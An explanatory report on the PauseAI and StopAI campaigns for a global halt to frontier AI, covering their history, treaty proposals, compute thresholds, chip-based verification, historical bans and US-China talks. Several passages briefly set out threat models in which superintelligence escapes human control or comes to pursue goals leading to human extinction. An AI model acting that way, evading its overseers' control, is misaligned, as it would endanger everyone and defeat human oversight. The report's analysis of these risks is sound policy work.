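# PauseAI and StopAI on whether a global halt to the AI race is achievable

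## The two groups and the race they want to stop

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI worldwide. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI, also written Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Both groups campaign against companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their members fear that these companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and that nobody will be able to control it and it could kill everyone. The groups disagree about how long a halt should last and whether activists may break the law to get one.

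The demand for a halt predates both groups. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. The letter inspired PauseAI's name, and the institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

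### From a chat server to a federation

Meindertsma put his job on hold in 2023 because, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI. He began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and recruited through a server on Discord, a group-chat service. Volunteers abroad then started their own groups. By September 2025 PauseAI counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute let it advertise four paid jobs.

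Maxime Fournes became PauseAI's chief executive late that year, as the group announced in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Fournes, a machine-learning engineer, took a sabbatical after the release of GPT-3.5, joined PauseAI in November 2023, and had been running its French chapter. Meindertsma moved to the board, which he chairs, and a small paid team now reports to it. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for support from mid-2026, that this team replaced a leadership group of around twenty volunteers and staff, a different subset of whom came to each meeting.

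PauseAI (2026) defined itself as a federation in its charter of 26 March. Informal local groups need approval to use its resources. Chapters must show that they can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together, and in return they get more help from the centre. Chapters have considerable autonomy, but da Rui and Fournes add that the centre can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. They put total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, across more than 15 countries. None of the organised groups is in Asia.

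PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, though the shared name has caused much confusion. Its head is Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she says the 2023 letter showed her a way to help that nobody was trying. She registered the group as a California nonprofit in January 2024, and PauseAI listed her among its national leaders for a time. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership over attacks on people's character, which it considers contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some readers welcomed the break but thought this a poor reason for it. The two organisations disagree about conduct, but both call for a treaty that pauses frontier AI.

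StopAI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI. Its founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, had both been active in PauseAI, and Reichstadter appears as a team leader on a 2024 list of its volunteers. Both wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. StopAI then blockaded OpenAI's offices, and arrests and a trial followed. Neither founder is still in the group, which says it removed them in 2025. As of April 2026, five co-leaders ran StopAI, and its work was still in San Francisco, at the laboratories' headquarters.

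### A pause or a permanent ban

PauseAI asks governments to sign a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Both conditions must be met, so a company that proved its superintelligence was safe would still not be allowed to build it. In its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) considers such a system too powerful for any one company or country to control.

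No one knows how long this would take, and PauseAI has become more careful not to seem to predict it. Its public statement called for a "temporary" pause until September 2025, when PauseAI dropped the word because some people read it as a prediction that the pause would be short. The 2024 proposal already allowed for the possibility that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, has no solution. In that case, PauseAI wrote, nobody should ever train such systems.

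The 2026 charter is milder than the proposal. In it, PauseAI writes, "We are not asking for AI development to stop permanently," and says the pause would end once binding international safety standards are in place. Governments could agree on such standards years before anyone knew how to make a superintelligence safe. The two documents are consistent only if the standards are so strict that only a demonstrably safe system could pass them. A supporter who joined because of the charter could reasonably accept an end to the pause that the proposal would forbid.

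StopAI's aim is unambiguous. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that Matthew Hall, the group's interim leader in November 2025, described the aim as a "permanent global ban" on superintelligence. The group's written proposal would start the ban earlier, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more capable than any one human across all domains. StopAI argues that the ban must be permanent because no experiment can show that an AGI will never come to want something that leads to human extinction. Without such proof, it argues, cures for cancer and fixes for the climate are not worth the risk.

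No experiment could prove that any machine is permanently safe, so the argument depends heavily on the further claim that a single failure here would be final. If that is right, and if nothing weaker than proof will do, PauseAI's safety condition can never be met either, and its pause is in effect a ban. The two demands would differ in practice if somebody found a convincing way to make these systems safe. PauseAI would then have to consider democratic control and, if that question also had an answer, let the work resume. StopAI would still oppose resuming, because it also objects to the mass unemployment and threat to democracy it associates with AGI, and believes that human thought should always remain "at the forefront of intelligence". It also wants a new American agency whose members must believe that AGI cannot be controlled, so nobody there would be able to weigh evidence to the contrary.

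StopAI's demands are broader as well. PauseAI would stop new training runs above roughly the level of GPT-4 but leave alone narrow tools such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. StopAI would also destroy existing general-purpose models at or above that level, which include practically every chatbot now in use, and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

Both groups start with a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures the size of a training run. StopAI wants to bring the limit down to 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times lower, and would rather risk a collapse of infrastructure than go slowly. It expects this to leave some room for specialised tools, and compares the limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But StopAI confuses a machine's speed, in operations per second,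 with the total number of operations used in training. An ordinary laptop performs 10^12 operations in seconds. A limit that low would rule out nearly every useful neural network, including those used in cancer scanners.

StopAI would count only the permanent ban as success. PauseAI wants a treaty in force, with means to check and enforce it, but da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Their goal is to prevent catastrophe, and they would support a better way to do that if one appeared. PauseAI US goes further, telling donors on its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, that most of its good effects will probably come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass, with or without a treaty. Its leader, Elmore, leaves open in *Pause World* whether alignment is possible or whether humanity would have to hold AI below some limit forever.

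### Why stopping alone does not work

PauseAI explains in its *Theory of Change* that it does not expect any single company or country to pause, because a company that builds the next system first stands to gain money and a country stands to gain power. In 2024 it still urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause first, though it doubted they would keep pausing for long if their rivals carried on. By 2026 its position had hardened, and Da Rui and Fournes describe the demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause".

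They call the race a coordination problem, meaning that many participants would accept a general halt, but each stays in because dropping out alone looks worse. StopAI does not use the phrase in its proposal, but it accepts the point. It writes that a ban in America would not be enough because continued development in China would still cause human extinction.

Da Rui and Fournes also blame fatalism. If enough people believe nobody can stop the race, nobody tries, and the race goes on. They see the same loop between governments. American hawks ask whether voters want China to win, American companies speed up, and China has a reason to speed up too.

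A small example, made up for this report, shows when this reasoning holds and when it fails. Neither group uses it. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to halt or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them. The numbers only rank outcomes from bad to good.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

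Both countries like a mutual halt best. It is worth 4 to each, while racing alone is worth 3, so neither wants to cheat. The danger is halting alone, which is worth 0. If A thinks B will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Halting is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will halt. A still races, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and halting 2.4. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Each can then point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be suspicious. This is the self-fulfilling fatalism that da Rui and Fournes describe, and they are correct in this case, because the race would end if each side were confident enough that the other would halt.

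If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner gains a lasting military or economic lead, and the other values stay the same, then racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even if A is certain that B will halt, A does better by racing, which gives it 5 rather than 4, so reassuring A about B doesn't change its choice. In this version, fatalists who predict a race are right, and they would be right even if nobody listened to them.

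A treaty can fix this by penalizing any country that races while the other halts. If the penalty is above 1, racing alone yields less than 4, and neither side gains by breaking a mutual halt. A penalty of exactly 2 restores the original table and its two-thirds threshold. A smaller penalty requires more trust, so at 1.5 each side must think the other more than 80% likely to halt. If a cheat has only an even chance of getting caught, the penalty must be twice as large to deter as well. But this kind of penalty can't start a halt, because a country that expects the other to race still gets 2 by racing and 0 by halting.

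So the activists have to change both what each side expects the other to do and how much each side gains by racing. Changing expectations achieves little if the gain from winning is large, and a well-designed penalty may go unused if nobody believes the other side will sign.

It is hard to say which version is closer to the real race, and PauseAI's own description fits both. Da Rui and Fournes write of leaders who feel trapped and would take a way out, which fits the first table. They also write of companies and states that are ready to gamble everyone's lives for a chance of winning, and that a treaty would have to bind against their will. The prize is 5 or more for these companies and states.

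A third group does not know about the danger, and da Rui and Fournes have high hopes of informing it. They argue that research would stop tomorrow if everyone believed what the heads of the AI companies believe. But the heads of the companies are racing despite that belief. PauseAI itself points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are both on record that the technology may kill everyone. Their decision to continue is equally consistent with feeling trapped and with thinking the odds are good.

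PauseAI has an obvious gap on the first task. It wants to weaken the belief that "they" will never stop, but for most American politicians "they" means China, where PauseAI has no chapter. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge this and want money to expand into Asia. PauseAI's other route to a halt belongs to the second task and needs much less trust between rivals. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train large AI systems, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped supplying the industry, everyone would have to pause at once.

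StopAI plans to win a ban first in the United States, where it says all the leading companies are, and then to help the people of China and Russia resist their governments if those governments do not follow. "We have faith that they will want what we want," StopAI writes. In the example, the United States would be in the box worth 0 until that faith proved justified.

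## The treaty PauseAI proposes and whether it could hold

PauseAI wants a treaty so that no government has to halt first and trust its rivals to follow. It set out detailed terms in October 2024 and has changed them since, partly because the summits it was counting on produced no binding agreements.

### From a summit to an agency

In the 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal, national leaders meet at a summit and agree on a treaty, which every member state of the United Nations then signs. The treaty creates an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Developers need the new agency's approval before they train a model above a certain size, and again before they release it. PauseAI gives a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as an example of that size. OpenAI's GPT-2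 had 1.5 billion in 2019, so the agency would have to review many projects that nobody expects to produce superintelligence.

Developers may train a general model above a much higher threshold only if they can guarantee its safety. The threshold applies to any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Inspectors oversee the training, and independent testers look for dangerous capabilities before release. PauseAI rightly warns against relying on such tests alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that changing a test's wording can significantly alter a model's results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that testing cannot yet certify a system as safe. An agency that applied the guarantee requirement strictly would therefore have to refuse every application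 above the threshold for now.

By February 2025 PauseAI had given up on the usual way of making treaties and was asking for a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. This fixed a flaw in the 2024 plan, under which any government could have held up the pause by not signing. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the United States and China, which PauseAI calls crucial, could each still block the pause by refusing to join.

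The same revision dropped the comparison with GPT-4 in favor of a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored about the same. Inspectors can check a score more easily than a general impression of capability, but MMLU is a poor measure of danger because it does not test hacking or deception. A developer could also keep a model's score down by leaving textbook knowledge out of its training.

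PauseAI's newest version of the proposal, dated 5 April 2026, now calls the agency the AI Safety Agency. It would let "a sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the release of a superhuman system even if the system is safe. The coalition could also object to the instructions or values that the makers give the system. PauseAI now describes democratic control much more concretely than it did in 2024, but the veto would also make a pause harder to end.

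### What the limits would catch

A common rule of thumb for the size of a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model makes a prediction, and four when the training program works out how to improve it.

Training a model with 4×10^11 parameters on 1.5×10^13 tokens of text, roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, takes 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP. The model has fewer than half the parameters PauseAI would allow, but its training uses more than three times the compute limit. To comply, its developer would have to cut the training text to about 4.2×10^12 tokens and accept a weaker model.

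The developer could also wait. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, an equally capable model would take 1.8×10^25 FLOP after one year and 0.9×10^25 after two, which the treaty would allow. Progress has been faster than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the model would fall under the limit in about 14 months. A single invention can save even more. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

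Some strong models already fall within the compute and parameter limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and has 6.7×10^11 parameters. Only the exam rule would have stopped it, since DeepSeek reported that it scored about 91% on MMLU. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* concedes that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

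PauseAI therefore considers two further limits, one on publishing more efficient algorithms and one on improving chips. It fears that somebody could one day train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* argues that governments could suppress dangerous software with the same means they use against child pornography. The comparison is weak because police can recognize an illegal image, while a training method may be a few lines of mathematics that one researcher can remember and another can rediscover. A limit on publishing also would not stop a company from using its own discoveries in secret.

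### How inspectors would know

Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes so much equipment. PauseAI estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 was 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months for a decade. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, electricity records show its consumption, and customs and bank records show who is buying chips. But an owner can build underground or next to another heavy user of power, and a country that makes its own chips leaves no customs records. PauseAI also wants inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies, and rewards for whistleblowers. The inspections need the host government's consent, and whistleblowers have to be willing to take the risk.

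Inspectors must find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are. PauseAI would leave most existing AI in use, so data centres would still be full of chips that can either run a chatbot or train its successor. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless work is hard to tell from dangerous work. This is harder still with a now common training method, in which developers have a model write many answers, grade them, and adjust the model towards the better ones. Much of the computing in such a training run looks like ordinary use. PauseAI's preferred remedy is new firmware, the software built into a chip, that would require a licence for computing beyond a set amount. It thinks this could be ready within a year, but notes that owners could tamper with such software.

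Control of the chip supply chain would help enforce a halt less than PauseAI suggests. ASML's most advanced machines have remote kill switches, and TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, so a few governments could stop most new production. But this would not switch off chips already in data centres or stop SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that makes AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines. PauseAI estimated that SMIC was about three years behind. A lasting halt therefore needs China to admit inspectors to its factories.

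Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence, have the most thorough answer to the problem of existing chips. Under their proposal, intelligence agencies and police would track the chips down, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen hidden chips running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. But if progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after two years the same capability would need a ninth of the compute, which those chips could supply in about five months.

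So the draft bans the research as well as the large training runs. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, few enough to watch. They admit that a few people working on a quite different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### Two rival treaties

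Scholefield and colleagues propose a third design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a halt begins only if official safety institutes find the danger too great.

| | PauseAI | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or 86% on MMLU (2025 version) | 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed from 10^22 | A compute threshold where strict oversight begins |
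| **What triggers a halt** | Crossing any limit without a guarantee of safety | Crossing the limit | A finding of unacceptable risk |
| **Enforcement** | Sanctions, and in extreme cases military force | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Audits, and orders to pause |
| **Exit** | Broad consensus on safety, plus democratic control | Years of success in alignment, and controls on misuse | Risk becomes acceptable |

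PauseAI's compute limit is ten times higher than MIRI's, so it restricts less ordinary research. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, that margin would be gone in about two years. Under MIRI's proposal, only the United States and China would initially sit on the council that governs the agreement. They should reach decisions faster than PauseAI's coalitions, but other countries would have to accept inspections under rules they had no vote on.

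The conditional treaty is probably the easiest to sign, because it stops nobody until the institutes find a danger. But it also puts off the hardest argument until a company already has a valuable and possibly dangerous model. The institutes would then need evidence that convinces governments, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe AI testing as an immature science. They cite Luca Righetti's suggestion of a randomised trial to test whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Scher and colleagues would rather stop earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police everyone who could run it.

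None of the three offers a good way to deal with open cheating by a great power. Sanctions might stop a small country. PauseAI's last resort, military force, is hardly a credible threat against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. In the earlier two-player example, a penalty deters cheating. Between the United States and China, that penalty would mostly be the other side's return to the race.

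### Whether a long halt needs an exit plan

Some people who fear superintelligence think a halt of many years is a mistake. They would prefer slow, managed development, in which researchers study each system before building a slightly stronger one and use AI to speed up alignment research. They argue that researchers cannot learn to control systems that nobody is allowed to build, and that a halt with no clear end might collapse at a bad moment. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns in *We're Not Ready* that if a ban covers only large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, lifting it could set off much faster progress and a more intense international race.

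The jump could be very large. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years, a rate that gives a 16-fold increase over ten years. Algorithms that improved threefold a year would multiply that by 59,000 over a decade, so the same budget would buy nearly a million times as much effective computing power. That estimate is surely too high, because algorithms would improve more slowly if nobody could test them on large models, but even a thousandfold jump would be alarming.

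PauseAI replies that chips and algorithms should be frozen too, and that development should resume only once there is broad agreement that developers can build these systems safely. This deals with the jump if the freeze holds. PauseAI would also approve some larger training runs for researchers to learn from, but only if their safety is assured. That is circular, because researchers want those runs to find out whether they can make such systems safe. If alignment research stalls, PauseAI's fallback is to enhance human intelligence by other means.

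Scher and colleagues argue more persuasively that managed development is a gamble. An AI may not be able to solve alignment until it is strong enough to be dangerous, and by then it may already be out of control. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that permits a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is and leaders can always end the halt early. They set fairly definite conditions for resuming development, including a strong research field that has been solving alignment problems for years and a single, globally monitored project.

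Managed development needs most of the same system as a halt. A company will fall behind if it slows down and its rivals don't, and a government can't check that they have slowed down without finding and monitoring the chips. The two camps could build that system together and argue later about when to use it to halt development. They would still disagree about whether any training run above today's frontier is worth the risk.

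### What earlier bans cost

PauseAI often points out that countries have given up technologies before. Its examples are real, but they differ from AI in how much countries had to sacrifice and how easily others could detect cheating.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent. It phased out CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* credits it with cutting emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99% since 1986. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI treaty would lack two of these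 advantages, because a secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere and nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence to sell.

Countries banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. They gave up very little, because soldiers had other weapons and could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance. The ban has no inspectors, so doctors would probably discover a breach when they examined the injured. That would be far too late with AI, which might kill everyone the first time it fails.

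Human cloning is in one respect closer to what PauseAI needs. By PauseAI's count, 60 countries have full or partial bans and there has been no verified clone, all without a binding treaty. But cloning a person offers no military advantage and little profit, and the procedure is dangerous for mother and child. Nobody knows how well the bans would hold if a clone were worth billions. Researchers in this field can also work in secret. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos, and the world learned of it in 2018 only after the babies were born.

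The Biological Weapons Convention, which PauseAI also cites, is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons worth having. A country that cheated on an AI treaty would stand to gain far more, so the treaty's inspections would have to work much better than those of any ban on PauseAI's list, except perhaps the nuclear ones.

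### Whether the United States and China would sign

PauseAI's *FAQ* asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. The most common objection to a pause, that China would win, doesn't address this demand. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a parody in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual agreement and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral pause.

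But PauseAI contributed to the confusion by arguing in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, could be enough at first because China seems "pretty far behind". Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months. If the United States stopped alone, it would barely have time to negotiate before it lost that lead.

If both countries must sign, the treaty depends on China being willing to sign and then comply. PauseAI notes that China regulates AI strictly and was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. PauseAI also thinks a government so keen on control has more to fear from a technology it cannot control. These are reasons to open talks, but little evidence that China would sign or comply. A government can censor chatbots and still want the most powerful AI, and one that is used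 to being in control may believe it can control this too.

Alexander adds that China is losing the race and so has more to gain from a halt. That is plausible, but a country that is behind may also suspect the leader's motives. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the United States' technological lead. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

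The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, while the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. At their next summit, in September, the two leaders agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and on a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count. These steps don't oblige either country to limit training, but they resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which governments build confidence and share information before they accept any limits.

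The supporter of a pause in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* also points out that Xi has expressed some concern about AI's dangers and has treated alignment as important. The supporter says this isn't very strong, but is more than the American government has done. Xi's concern doesn't commit Beijing to anything, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody in power there takes the danger seriously.

David Gould, a member of PauseAI Australia, initially thought there was about a 15% chance of a pause treaty. Recent events have raised his estimate, but he writes that it is still "nowhere near 50%".

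## How public pressure is supposed to produce a treaty

PauseAI leaves most treaty drafting to groups such as MIRI and concentrates on making politicians want to sign a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians have already heard good arguments and seen good proposals but lack a constituency, meaning voters organised around an issue in numbers that politicians can see and count.

### Making it cheap to agree

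Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause:

1. The public demands it visibly enough that leaders gain by signing.
2. Experts and other influential people agree that pausing is the responsible choice.
3. Several major powers want it enough to make staying out unattractive.
4. Somebody has a technical and legal plan ready.
5. Somebody can turn a sudden crisis into political action before attention fades.

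PauseAI says it can help build public demand, create political will in major powers and respond to a crisis. It leaves consensus-building to credible experts and planning to policy organisations. Its claim about major powers is by far the most ambitious, since it has no chapter in the United States or China.

Their main example is an imaginary member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI, believes it and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, annoy an industry that her government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. Her voters never write to her about it. If they had been writing for six months and would remember the issue at the next election, she could act on the same briefing at an acceptable political risk.

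At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, told the organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support. This is some evidence that politicians who agree with the campaign hold back because they lack public support. But it is one politician's remark, as reported by PauseAI, and asking campaigners for more public support can also be a polite way to avoid making a commitment.

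Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians who privately fear AI to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep his clients, while one who loses alone goes broke. Fournes argues that these politicians keep quiet for the same reason, and that with a large, respectable movement behind them they would not be speaking out alone. The movement could have this effect even where it is too small to swing an election.

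Da Rui and Fournes say that four qualities impress politicians: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They take the list from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements. On this view, a clumsy letter does nearly as much good as an eloquent one, because it shows that a voter made the effort to find out whom to write to and what to say. But Activoice, PauseAI's lobbying tool, removes most of that effort by letting supporters email a representative in under a minute. It produces more emails, but each is weaker evidence of commitment.

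### From a handful of people to a reported thousand

PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023, drew a handful of people. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of two people at the first protest in Britain. The group then spread quickly. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) advertised another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to hold the first international summit on AI safety. In May 2024 PauseAI protested in thirteen countries. The crowds stayed small, though, and a London protest in the summer of 2025 drew only a few dozen people.

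The march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. The marchers walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They wanted the heads of the AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Demis Hassabis had already done in principle.

Estimates of the turnout range from 100 to "thousands". *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) put the opening rally at 100 people. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave about 300 at the peak, and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. These figures can all be right, because they cover the start, the peak and the whole day. The claim of "thousands", made by a media volunteer in Extinction Rebellion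 UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), is inconsistent with all the other counts.

PauseAI held its Brussels conference the same month. Eight MEPs attended, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main speech, and the panellists came from four political families. Around the same time, twelve chapters ran a joint campaign on the AI summit in India, and supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of emails to their representatives.

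PauseAI's rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Mills gives no source for the number, which may well be PauseAI's own, so it is less reliable than the figures for February. Two weeks later, several hundred people joined a protest by the Swedish chapter in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), which relied on reports in other Swedish media.

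If the counts of 300 in February and 1,000 in November are both right, attendance doubled about every five months. At that pace, a rally would reach 100,000 people in the second half of 2029. Da Rui and Fournes want the movement to reach critical mass within two to three years of mid-2026, so even this growth would be slightly too slow if critical mass means crowds of that size. Two counts are weak evidence of a trend. Pull the Plug brought part of the February crowd, and an unusual burst of alarm in September probably increased turnout in November.

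PauseAI has done all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year, while the Future of Life Institute, by Fournes's figure, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes warned that their money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and expand into Asia, and $3.5 million to do everything they wanted, including paid campaigns.

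PauseAI was still holding protests in November and December, so it continued past its October deadline. It is less clear whether the central team found the money, because national chapters can keep going without it. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

### Why support in polls is not enough

In a 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians about AI, 60% of British respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to stop AI from exceeding human abilities. The poll is old and was commissioned by a campaign group, but a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay that CeSIA's more recent survey also found support for slowing down or pausing. The same commenter says few people treat the issue as a priority.

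A founder of PauseAI Australia had seen surveys in which four-fifths of respondents worried about AI's negative effects and a fifth thought it might cause extinction within twenty years. Then a politician's aide told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He found this hard to believe at the time, but now accepts that people can be worried without contacting anyone.

A politician has reason to distinguish voters who favour a ban from those who would change their vote over it. Suppose 60% of voters favour a ban, but only 1% of those would switch. Another 20% oppose it, and 5% of them would switch because they expect to lose jobs or investment. By backing the ban, the politician gains 0.6% of the electorate and loses 1%. Winning over more of the public would close that gap only slowly. If more than 1.7% of supporters would switch, the politician would gain more votes than they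 lose. This is roughly what PauseAI is trying to achieve.

Events may do more than leaflets to create that commitment. Research by Social Change Lab, reported in Transformer, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. In its second joint campaign, PauseAI starts with people's fear of unemployment and tries to move them to concern about extinction. In France, the campaign produced three simultaneous demonstrations, more than seventy personal testimonies and an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers.

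### Whether pressure has moved anyone

PauseAI's best evidence of influence on a company comes from an open letter to Hassabis in August 2025, signed by sixty politicians, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. *Time* magazine's article on the letter revealed that Google had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended to do so anyway, but embarrassment often works when a request is specific and easy to meet, as this one was, whereas halting a training run would be a much greater sacrifice for the company.

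Da Rui and Fournes also say the Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest conditional limits on developing models beyond certain capabilities, though the idea has not yet gone further.

Organised voters had less to do with the larger moves of 2026. Anthropic publicly supported having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The February march had asked its chief executive for something similar, but da Rui and Fournes cite the statement as a sign of changing opinion and do not claim to have caused it. The CeSIA commenter says announcements by the three leading companies and some of their employees made it easier for other people to support a pause. This reverses PauseAI's theory, in which the public makes it safe for powerful people to speak.

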